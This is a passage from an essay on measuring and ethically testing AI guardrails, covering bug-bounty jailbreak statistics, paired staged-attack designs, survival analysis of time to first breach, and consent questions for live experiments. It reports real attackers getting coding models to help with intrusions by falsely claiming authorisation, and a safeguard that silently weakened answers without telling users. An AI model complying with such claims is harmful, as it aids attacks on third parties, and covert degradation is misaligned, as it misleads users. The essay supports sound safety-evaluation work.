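| Automated attack sets | Thousands of identical attacks for every configuration | Techniques that nobody has thought of yet |
| Expert red teams | Skilled people who adapt to the defence | Numbers, since few people have the skill |
| Bug bounties | Many people, paid only if they succeed | People who want the harmful help itself |
| Test attacks sent through the live system | A check of everything the company has deployed | Real motives |
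| Replay of recorded attacks | The wording that attackers actually used | Their reactions to a different configuration |
| Decoys | Real attackers | A link to how often they attack the real service |

### Automated attacks and replays

According to its announcement, Anthropic ran 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the first Constitutional Classifiers, which cut the breach rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

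The researchers also replayed attacks written by people, running a random 10% of the queries from their bug bounty against several configurations. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Configuration | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
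| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The model with safety training but no classifiers had a breach rate of 86% on one set of attacks and 14% on the other. The tests used different versions of the model and different standards of success, but much of the gap probably comes from the attacks. The replayed queries often failed even against the model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Neither figure is a good estimate of the breach rate for real attackers.

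The relative improvement was more stable than the absolute success rate. Classifiers cut successes by a factor of about 20 on the generated attacks and 28 on the replayed ones. Two tests with different classifiers can't show that this holds generally, but a company that only wants to know whether one guardrail is better than another needs the ratio more than the absolute rate.

A replay can still favour the guardrail that the attacks weren't written to beat. The testers had written their queries to get past a particular prototype, and a newer set of classifiers did even better on them. Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative, because nobody had been trying to beat the newer version. Replaying real attacks from A's log has the same bias, especially if the company replays only the breaches, because A failed on all of them.

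### Paying people to attack

Anthropic received 800 applications for the bug bounty described in the 2025 paper and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the published claim is "over 3,000". Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions and paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour.

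No tester got the model to answer all ten questions. The most successful tester got only six answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, even with all of that person's reports combined. But the result depended on how hard the questions were. At the half-detail standard, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. With ten easier questions, a tester might have found a universal jailbreak.

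The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic later measured the 4.4% breach rate and the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals using a different set of classifiers. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict configuration could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but it did not show whether a usable one could.

The public demonstration in February 2025 tested a more practical version. Four participants got through all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had a truly universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats, but these figures include only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried. The four who passed every question were therefore 1.2% of the reported participants, or 0.03% of everyone who tried.

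Anthropic thinks the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated the most persistent users and patched the weaknesses they found.

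Cunningham and colleagues put the production system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* through about 1,736 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. No jailbreak that testers found answered all eight. One discovery in 1,736 hours is a low rate, but with a single event the 95% interval runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

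For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues changed the test by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and the samples should have made these systems easier to beat, which strengthens the case that they are more robust than the older ones. The new questions could have made them easier or harder to beat.

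A footnote in the same paper shows that results depend heavily on who is testing. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries to the two-stage system that preceded the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their success rate would be about one in 190,000 queries. Yet experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. More failed attempts by testers like the bounty participants would have lowered the limit without making it more relevant to those experts.

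### Running the same attacks against both configurations

In live traffic, each attack is tested against only one configuration, but a company can run a staged attack against both. Suppose the hypothetical service stages 1,000 attacks, with the same breach rates as in live traffic.

| | B stops the attack | B lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops the attack | 950 | 10 | 960 |
| A lets it through | 30 | 10 | 40 |
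| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The two configurations agree on 960 attacks, which therefore say nothing about which is better. If A and B were equally good, the other 40 would split evenly on average, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even. With b attacks that only A lets through and c that only B lets through, the statistic is

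(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Two equally good configurations would produce a value of 10 or more less than once in 500 tests.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of attacks needed. The company needs about 29 disagreements for 80% power, as in the randomised shadow experiment. Four in every 100 attacks produce a disagreement, so about 725 attacks are enough. With a separate set of attacks for each configuration, it would need about 1,140 per set, or 2,280 in total. Pairing also removes the risk that one configuration happens to get the harder attacks.

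If many of the attacks are rewordings of one idea, the design effect applies, as it does to live campaigns. The model's answers to the same attack also vary, so the company can run each attack several times against both configurations and compare its success rates.

However, a fixed set of attacks can't adapt. To avoid favouring the newer configuration, the company could have testers develop half the attacks against A and half against B, then run them all against both. It would still learn only whether attacks transfer between configurations. To find out how hard B is for a determined attacker to beat, the company needs to have testers attack B directly and measure their effort.

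### Hours to the first breach

One measure is the time each tester takes to get past the guardrail for the first time. It includes the time spent learning, so it suits attackers who adapt. A tester may fail 300 times, find a technique and then succeed 50 times in a row. The breach rate per attempt would then depend mostly on how long the tester continued after the first breach, while the time to first breach would stay the same.

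Leaving out testers who never succeed can reverse the result, as in this hypothetical test where ten people attack each configuration for up to 40 hours.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who succeed | 5, after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 hours | 2, after 10 and 20 hours |
| Testers who stop at 40 hours without success | 5 | 8 |
| Average time among those who succeed | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| Total hours before success or stopping | 280 | 350 |
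| Hours of effort per first breach | 56 | 175 |

B takes about three times as much effort to breach when the calculation includes the eight people who spent 40 hours each on it without success. Counting only those who succeeded leaves out these 320 hours and makes B look slightly easier to beat. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call such observations censored, meaning that the event, if it ever happens, happens after the last observation. Seven breaches are still weak evidence, because equally good configurations would favour B this strongly about 15% of the time.

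Cunningham and colleagues report that finding a high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours. This average includes only successful searches, so it understates the effort a typical tester would need.

Hours per breach also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every hour, which was clearly untrue of the public demonstration, where all four successes came in the last two days. A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this assumption. It estimates the share of testers who still haven't succeeded after each hour, and each success lowers it by a fraction equal to one divided by the number still trying. Under A, the curve is at 80% after two successes, with eight people left. If one of them quits at 12 hours, that person is counted as still trying only until then. Seven remain, so the success at 15 hours lowers the curve to 80% × 6/7, or 69%.

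This works if testers quit for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. If the least able testers give up first, the curve reflects the more able ones who stayed, and the configuration looks weaker than it would against the whole group. If the best testers leave for a better-paid bounty, the configuration looks stronger.

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to automated attacks on AI agents. Their attacking system tries up to ten plans for each harmful task and stops at the first success, so "time" is the number of plans tried. If all ten fail, they record the time as infinite. They then add up the share of tasks breached within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. If the first plan breaches 60% of tasks and later plans breach no more, the total is 6. If the same 60% are breached only on the tenth plan, the total is 0.6, although the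 final success rate is the same.

They also estimate hazard ratios, which compare conditions by the chance that the next plan succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. Each task has its own baseline, so, as with pairing, an easy task under one condition is never compared with a hard task under another.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of attacks over several rounds of conversation, shows how censoring appears in published results. In conversations classed as high-risk, the model typically became inconsistent after about four rounds. In the low-risk group, the typical time was about eight rounds or more. A more exact figure wasn't possible because the test ended there.

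### Test attacks inside a live organisation

A laboratory copy of a guardrail may work better than the deployed one. In the bug bounty for the 2025 paper, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment. After the classifier flagged an answer, up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) could still reach the user. No test of the classifier alone would have found this fault. Regthis test attacks sent regularly through every kind of traffic could also have exposed the 11-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days.

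Testers don't have to know about a guardrail to test it. When Anthropic first ran its nuclear classifier on live traffic, it flagged prompts from members of Anthropic's own red team, who were doing routine tests without knowing that the classifier was there. Live use also showed that the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, an error that the synthetic tests had missed.

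The most thorough evidence on staged attacks inside a working organisation comes from phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, about 148,000 in total. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

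Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%). An effect this small would be very hard to detect from real phishing emails, which arrive unpredictably and which nobody labels, but the simulated emails provided more than enough events.

The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. If the organisation had sent the vacation email before the training and the password email afterwards, the failure rate would have fallen by 29 percentage points even if the training had no effect. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of the training from that of the email because both the trained and the control groups received every email. A company that tests A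 with last year's attacks and B with this year's cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from switching to B or from the change in attacks.

Repeated attacks also exposed failures that a single attack missed. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, so most of those who clicked had passed the first test.

Earlier laboratory studies had been more favourable to training. Their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and in one study they spent 15 minutes. At UC San Diego Health, over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The laboratory studies may have correctly measured how training affects people who pay attention, but most employees don't pay attention to it.

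The trial also had a technical problem that could occur in guardrail tests. In two of the months, a wrong setting let the ordinary email filter quarantine nearly all the simulated emails for one part of the control group. Counting these as attacks that employees resisted would have made the control group look better than it was, so Ho and colleagues excluded them. Similarly, if an account limit or a ban stops a staged attack before it reaches the classifier, the company needs to record which layer stopped it.

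### What real attackers do

The phishing trial staged attacks on people who behaved naturally. A guardrail test also stages its attacks, and the classifier responds as it would to the same text from a real attacker, because its response doesn't depend on who wrote the text. So the company needs to know how real attackers differ from its testers.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analyses logs of real attackers' conversations with AI coding tools. It reports that guardrails gave little protection and that the attackers used no sophisticated disguises. They usually claimed to have permission or to own the system they were attacking, and the model complied. Sysdig, a security company, summarises a similar case from a separate investigation by Gambit Security. When Claude refused to log in to a company's live system, a suspected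 ransomware affiliate opened a new session and claimed to be authorised, and Claude went ahead.

The bounty participants were paid to get fixed questions about weapons past a classifier built to block them. The Talos logs instead concern hacking, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target. Blocking a bounty's elaborate attacks is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail would stop someone who lies about having permission.

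The difference can change which configuration is better. Suppose that A and B have these breach rates:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate attacks | 10% | 2% |
| Plain claims of permission | 2% | 3% |
| Staged test, 90% elaborate | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Real traffic, 5% elaborate | 2.4% | 3.0% |

B does much better on the staged test but would let through more real attacks. If the company knows the real mix of attacks, it can correct for this by weighting its staged results to match, provided it has tested enough attacks of each kind.

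The logs don't provide that mix. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the logs by accident. Hackers who do that are probably less careful than average and may use simpler methods. Talos also doesn't give a breach rate, and couldn't easily calculate one, because it often couldn't tell whether someone was a criminal or a security tester with a real client. Its examples also include refusals. Some models demanded written authorisation, and one began to resist the operator of an attack tool only after it had written the working parts.

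Providers' records have a different bias. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of real misuse that Anthropic investigated, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Its cases exclude attackers who avoided Anthropic's detection, whereas Talos found people who had failed to protect their own files. Techniques that are common in both collections should make up a large share of the staged attacks, but attackers who avoid detection and protect their files may still be using techniques that appear in neither.

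A company could also set up a decoy, such as a service that appears to have weak guardrails but withholds anything dangerous. Talos saw one attacker give up on a guarded model and move to an uncensored one, and a decoy might attract such people. The decoy would record what they want and how they ask for it. But the number of visitors would depend on how the company advertised the decoy, so the company couldn't use that number to estimate how often people attack the real service. Attackers who can already get past the real guardrails would have little reason to visit the decoy, and any who did might soon notice that its answers were useless.

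### Combining staged and live estimates

Since staged attacks can't supply the number of real ones, the company has to estimate that from live traffic. This is easier than counting live breaches, because on the invented service attacks are 25 to 50 times as common. Suppose reviewers estimate 100 attacks a day, with a 95% interval of 50 to 200 after allowing for campaigns and for attacks they missed. In the paired test, B let through 20 of 1,000 staged attacks, or 2%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The estimate for the whole service on B is then

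100 attacks a day × 0.02 = 2 breaches a day

Multiplying the two lower limits and the two upper limits would give a range of 0.65 to 6.2, which is too wide, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction at once. The number of attacks is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way and the breach rate by a factor of about 1.54. If the two errors are independent, the combined factor f follows from

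ln f = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.54)²] ≈ 0.82

so f is about 2.3, and the interval is 0.9 to 4.5 breaches a day. The same method gives the interval for A. For the comparison between A and B, the company can also use the pairing.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches per day with all traffic on A | 4 | 1.9 to 8.5 |
| Breaches per day with all traffic on B | 2 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Breaches prevented per day by moving from A to B | 2 | 0.6 to 4.7 |
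| Relative reduction | 50% | 22% to 68% |

B is clearly better on these attacks, even though the intervals for A and B overlap considerably. The main uncertainty, the number of attacks, affects both configurations equally and cancels out of the relative reduction.

More staged attacks would make the estimate of the reduction more precise but would barely improve the estimate of the number of breaches. With 10,000 staged attacks instead of 1,000, B's interval for breaches would narrow only from 0.9–4.5 to about 1.0–4.1. The company would do better to spend the money on reviewers who can help estimate the number of real attacks more precisely.

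So far the calculation assumes that real attackers succeed as often as the testers did. If their success rate could be up to three times higher or lower, adding that factor to the formula in the same way as the others widens B's interval to about 0.5–7.9 breaches a day. More staged testing cannot reduce this part of the uncertainty.

The company can check the staged estimate against the breaches found in live traffic. With B on all traffic, the staged estimate is about 60 breaches a month. If reviewers find only 15, real attackers may be less successful than the testers, there may be fewer attacks than estimated, or the reviewers may be missing most of the breaches. The company can check the last possibility by mixing staged breaches into the conversations that reviewers read and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers catch nearly all of them, the company can lower its estimate, but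 only for breaches that look like the staged ones.

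## Whether it is right to experiment on protection

Staged attacks put almost nobody at risk, but only live traffic can show how real attackers fare against a configuration. A company that wants to find out has to ask whether it may leave part of its traffic less protected for that purpose. The argument that it may not has four premises:

1. One arm has weaker protection than the other, so some people suffer harm that the company could have prevented.
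2. Many of those people have never used the service.
3. None of them agreed to the experiment.
4. It is wrong to expose people to preventable harm without their agreement.

If all four premises hold, the experiment is wrong no matter how much the company learns from it. Few people would reject the moral premise, so the argument depends on whether the harm was preventable and whose agreement counts.

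### Does anyone know which arm is weaker?

The company could have prevented the harm only if it could have known which arm was weaker. In medical ethics, equipoise means real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better, and many ethicists consider it a condition for assigning patients at random. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) note in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that many ethicists would call a trial unethical if it gave some patients a treatment that doctors already knew was worse than standard care.

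An experiment that switches a guardrail off in one arm fails this condition if the guardrail protects against serious harm. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped the great majority of generated attacks. They may have a much smaller effect on real attackers, but hardly anyone doubts that they hinder them. Equipoise is more plausible for guardrails against minor harms. A classifier that blocks low-risk cybersecurity requests may stop so few attackers, and so many people fixing their own software, that nobody can say whether it does more good than harm.

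Two versions of a guardrail are better candidates for an experiment, but the company's own testing beforehand can end the equipoise by showing which version is likely better. In the paired test on the invented service, 30 staged attacks got past only A and 10 got past only B, which favors B. The company can still be uncertain which version works better against real attackers if it has a specific reason, for example that its testers used elaborate techniques while real attackers mostly just claim to have permission.

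The company also has to be clear about what it is uncertain of. If B has fewer breaches but more false refusals, experts may disagree about which configuration is better overall but agree about which lets more attackers through. Meyer and colleagues mention a similar case, the trial that compared mastectomy with lumpectomy. Patients may have preferred the side effects of one operation even though experts didn't know which worked better. A patient with such a preference can decline to take part. With guardrails, users benefit from fewer refusals, but the harm from more breaches falls largely on other people, who can't decline.

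Equipoise can also end before the experiment does. After two weeks, the expected count on the invented service is 28 breaches under A and 14 under B. With those counts, a company that started with no preference would be about 98% sure that B is better, with nine days of the planned experiment left.

### What a 23-day test costs

If B is better, there are three breaches a day during the experiment, compared with two if everyone were on B and four if everyone were on A. Testing for 23 days therefore results in about 23 more breaches than launching B at once, and about 23 fewer than leaving everyone on A.

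The company could count on avoiding the 23 additional breaches only if it already knew which configuration was better. Suppose it knows that one configuration has a breach rate of 2% and the other 4%, but considers each equally likely to be the better one. Launching B untested would then lead to either two or four breaches a day, for an average of three, the same as in the experiment. For a company in true equipoise, the test therefore adds no breaches on average while it runs, and afterwards it prevents an average of one breach a day compared with guessing.

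The test becomes harder to justify as the company grows more confident in B, because the company expects the test to do more harm and provide less information. The table's figures are based on the company keeping, after the test, whichever arm had fewer breaches. That choice would be wrong in fewer than one in 300 experiments.

| Confidence that B is better | Expected extra breaches during the test | Expected breaches prevented per day afterwards | Days after the test until it has paid for itself |
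|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.2 | 92 |
| 95% | 21 | 0.1 | 207 |

At 80% confidence, the winning configuration has to stay in use until 58 days after the test starts to prevent as many breaches as the test added. Anthropic changed its Fable guardrails about every six weeks in the second half of 2026. At that pace, a company would replace both configurations too early to offset the added breaches, unless the test result also helped it design the next configuration. When attacks come in campaigns of 50 and ρ = 0.5, the experiment lasts 580 days and adds about 580 breaches if B is better, and neither configuration is likely to stay in use that long.

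The company also has to act on what it finds. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a 2020 project in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and according to the filings, which Meta disputes, the company then shut the research down. In a guardrail test, only the decision that the results inform can justify the breaches in the weaker arm. The company should therefore write down before the test what it will do after each possible result.

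### When one breach could be a catastrophe

The experiment causes about 23 extra breaches, however common attacks are. Detecting that B halves the breach rate takes 68 breaches, about 45 in A's arm and 23 in B's. With all traffic on B, there would have been about 45 breaches over the same period. The other 23 happen only because half the traffic is on A. If attacks are rarer, the experiment takes longer to reach 68 breaches.

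For the most dangerous requests, of which the invented service receives one a day, a conclusive experiment would take more than six years and cause about 23 additional severe breaches. B has about seven fewer severe breaches a year than A, so using B for long enough afterwards could prevent as many breaches as the experiment added. But this comparison is valid only if preventing later breaches can make up for earlier ones. If one breach could help someone start an epidemic, there may be no later period in which to make up for it, and B would save different people from those who died.

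An ordinary 23-day test carries some of the same danger, because severe attacks arrive along with all the others. It has about a one-in-five chance of causing at least one additional severe breach. If a severe breach counts as much as 125 ordinary ones, as in the earlier example with Anthropic's draft severity scale, this risk adds the equivalent of about 29 ordinary breaches to the expected harm. The company would learn almost nothing about severe breaches, since 23 days will usually contain at most one.

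### People who never used the service

In a drug trial, the patients who take the risk may also benefit, and the doctor can ask for their consent first. A guardrail experiment assigns attackers to arms, but the harm may fall on someone outside the experiment, such as a hospital whose files an attacker encrypts. Nobody knows in advance which hospital will be attacked, so the service can't ask it for consent. Asking all users instead would not help, because they can't accept a risk on the hospital's behalf.

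Current practice focuses on users, and even they are often not asked for consent. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms don't seek consent for A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions), and users rarely find out about them. The paper describes the risk as usually minimal, because most of these tests compare messages or formats. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform. The ethics board of the University of Texas at Austin approved it without informed consent because the researchers saw only aggregate data. That reason is sensible if the main danger is a loss of privacy, but it doesn't apply to a test whose victims aren't in the data.

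But third parties didn't consent to configuration A or configuration B either. Any configuration lets some attacks through, and the company never asks potential victims before choosing one. Meyer and colleagues point out that, for policies in general, a manager who imposes one policy on everyone has no more consent than a manager who tests two policies on half the people each. If the company is in equipoise, the lack of consent therefore can't make the test worse than an untested launch. If the company knows that B is better, potential victims have good reason to object to A, whether it covers half the traffic or all of it. The lack of consent therefore adds little to the objection once it is clear whether the company is in equipoise.

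Another objection is that randomisation treats people unequally even when their circumstances are the same. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses trials that gave money to some poor households but not to others just as poor. In Kenya and South Africa, some of those left out considered this unfair, and there is evidence that such divisions can cause resentment and even conflict. Guardrail experiments mostly avoid this problem for third parties, who aren't assigned to either arm. The hospital faces the attackers in both arms, as does every other hospital. The objection does apply to ordinary users, since some will get more false refusals than others purely by chance, but that is a much smaller grievance.

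### Accepting either policy but not the test

If the company moves everyone from A to B overnight, it also exposes people to a configuration whose failures it doesn't know. It is experimenting on the whole population without a comparison group, so it can't learn much. In the lecture *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argued that organisations such as health systems, businesses and schools often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control the means of finding out what their policies do.

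People tend to rate an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than simply introducing either one. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues asked people to rate a decision to introduce one policy, to introduce another, or to run a randomised experiment comparing the two. In one story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 to putting them on posters, and 2.74 to testing badges against posters. The pattern was weaker but still present in a story about a walk-in clinic, where patients get one of two blood pressure drugs depending on which doctor is free, so chance decides which drug they get even without an experiment. In the four experiments where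 the researchers analysed comments, 18% of participants who read about a test complained that nobody had been asked or told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, even though the patients in those stories hadn't been asked either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people object to the policies being tested, not to the testing. For example, suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. 30% would object to a dessert containing either ingredient, but 60% would object to an experiment that assigned the two desserts at random, even if nobody minded experiments. Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how individuals would have rated both policies, and compared the experiment with the one each person liked less. In the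 seven of nine scenarios they reanalysed, the aversion disappeared, with average ratings of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policy.

They had a different complaint about the hospital story. Readers learn only from the version with the experiment that the director has two ways to save lives and gives each patient just one, for no stated reason. They may object to that rather than to the randomisation. The same complaint applies to guardrails, because a company that has both A and B could often block whatever either would block.

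Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the test scored lower on average than each person's less preferred policy. The exception was the design of self-driving cars. Overall, 24% of participants called the test inappropriate but neither policy inappropriate. While 44% ranked the test as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion among clinicians and the public*, report that clinicians often share this aversion to experiments.

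The dispute continues. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presents a 2023 study by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis as a refutation. They repeated the original study and got the same result, but concluded from six varied versions that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the six versions changed many things at once, including the number of hospitals and the questions asked, and that some of the measures still showed the aversion. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that a sizeable minority dislikes some experiments on acceptable policies, and that the wording matters.

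Even this much may influence what institutions do. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase them in so that researchers could study them. A company could face the same pressure, since a leaked experiment is more likely to make the news than an untested launch of B.

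But all these studies concern policies that most participants found acceptable, so they do not justify an arm that people would reject if everyone got it. Dietvorst and colleagues advise avoiding objectionable policies, which suggests a simple check for guardrail experiments. The company should be willing to announce publicly that the weaker arm's configuration will apply to everyone. It could do so for a configuration it already uses, but hardly for one with the biological classifiers switched off.

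### Holdouts and fraud budgets

Meta runs experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram. Its page *Integrity holdouts*, last updated in March 2026, explains that the company delays enforcement on a small subset of rule-breaking content by up to 28 days to measure what enforcement achieves. An undated copy of the page from Meta, probably an older one, gives a limit of seven days. Meta never delays enforcement on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.

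The holdouts resemble turning the guardrail off more than comparing guardrails A and B, since Meta has already decided that the content breaks its rules. They are easier to defend than the same experiment on an AI service because the exposure ends when Meta removes the post, whereas a company can't take back help that an attacker has already received. But a post may reach most of its audience within days, and a 28-day delay is then close to no enforcement. Meta calls the subset small without giving a number, and lists hate speech among the problems that such testing helps it reduce. The people a hateful post targets haven't agreed to let it stay up, and some may not use Facebook.

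The holdouts appear to have drawn far less criticism than Facebook's emotional contagion study. For one week, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that about 700,000 users saw, to test whether their own posts would change. The results caused an outcry when they appeared in 2014, and Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* still discusses the study as a leading example of a controversial test. Leaving hate speech online for weeks may well do more harm than slightly altering a feed, so public anger is a poor guide to how harmful an experiment is.

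Stripe's practice of releasing a few payments that it would otherwise block is the easiest of these cases to justify, although here too some of the losses fall on others. As Manapat explains, when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the card processor takes the money back from the merchant, who has usually shipped the goods by then. But Stripe knows how much each merchant lost because of the test and can repay the full amount. It can also decide in advance how much to lose in a month and stop when it gets there. An AI company can't set such a limit for breaches, because it finds only some of them, seldom learns who was harmed, and can't compensate someone for an injury or a death.

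### How much to tell users

Announcing the details of a guardrail experiment would spoil it, since attackers who know how the arms differ can look for the weaker one. Secrecy also causes problems, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026 with the hidden safeguard on Fable 5. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, the safeguard made Fable less effective at the task, for instance by modifying the prompt, without the user being told. It did not refuse the request or pass it to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's long technical documentation but left it out of the launch announcement, which described three visible ones.

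The essay's best argument for secrecy is that automated searches for jailbreaks depend on feedback, and a slightly worse answer doesn't give the attacker the clear signal that a visible refusal does. The essay also raises the question of why, if this works, Anthropic hadn't hidden its safeguards against cyberattacks, where more seems to be at stake. In the comments, one reader predicted that well-funded attackers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours, so that only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted that attackers who had never seen the model at full strength could tell the difference.

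One argument against secrecy is that it makes false alarms harder to measure. Users who see a refusal can report it as a mistake, and such reports have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. But users can't report an intervention they don't notice. On the invented service, 0.03% of traffic would be 3,000 conversations a day in which any false alarm would go unreported. Some safety researchers also hesitated to use the model at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days of the launch.

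A guardrail experiment doesn't need this kind of secrecy. The company can show every refusal in both arms, with the same wording and the same way to complain, and hide only which configuration produced it. It can also disclose publicly that it compares guardrails on live traffic, how long it does so, and which kinds of harm it excludes, much as Meta does. Persistent attackers probe the safeguards anyway and would learn little from such a notice. Once neither configuration is in use, the company can publish the results. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* mentions a final debriefing as an option when advance disclosure might distort an experiment. Publication is the only notice third parties can get.

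Companies that expect objections to an experiment may be tempted not to disclose it. Meyer and colleagues warned in 2019, in a passage that Aarhus University quotes, that policymakers who fear a backlash may give up on randomised evaluations or conduct them "in secret". If people then discovered the experiment, the damage would be greater than if they had been told about it.

### What the law requires

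The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has rules for testing AI systems in real-world conditions, but they probably don't cover an experiment that compares two guardrail configurations on a general chatbot already on sale. The rules concern tests of high-risk systems, in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, before those systems go on the market. The provider needs approval for a testing plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of participants. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the test may last up to six months, with one extension.

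A more relevant part of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to carry out adversarial testing. Removing protection against biological weapons from half of a company's traffic would be hard to reconcile with the duty to mitigate. Comparing two configurations that both offer serious protection seems compatible with that duty, and might even count as part of the assessment.

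The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does apply to such experiments, because the company processes people's conversations. The company needs a legal basis for this, and it can rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent if users' interests don't outweigh them. It has to tell users what it does with their data, and if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, it has to assess that risk first. Most of these duties protect the people whose data the company holds, who usually won't include the patients of a hospital that an attacker in A's arm shuts down.

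American rules also leave gaps. Meyer and colleagues point out that tests like the one with badges and posters often count as "quality improvement", so federal research rules, including those on ethics review and consent, don't apply to them. A technology company could describe a guardrail test as quality improvement too. An experiment may therefore be lawful even if nobody outside the company has examined it and the people most at risk have no say in it.

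### Designs that expose fewer people

An experiment can avoid weakening anyone's protection by adding protection for one group and leaving the other group's unchanged. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months, while the comparison group kept its usual feed. It found no measurable effect on users' beliefs or attitudes. A guardrail test can use the same design if everyone starts on A and half the traffic moves to B.

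If everyone starts on B and half the traffic moves to A, the test has the same two arms and the same three breaches a day. The only difference is what people had before, which matters somewhat because they may have come to rely on the existing protection. But a company could exploit this distinction by keeping a weak configuration longer than necessary, so that every later test appears to add protection. If the company already has strong evidence for B, it should launch B, whatever the starting point.

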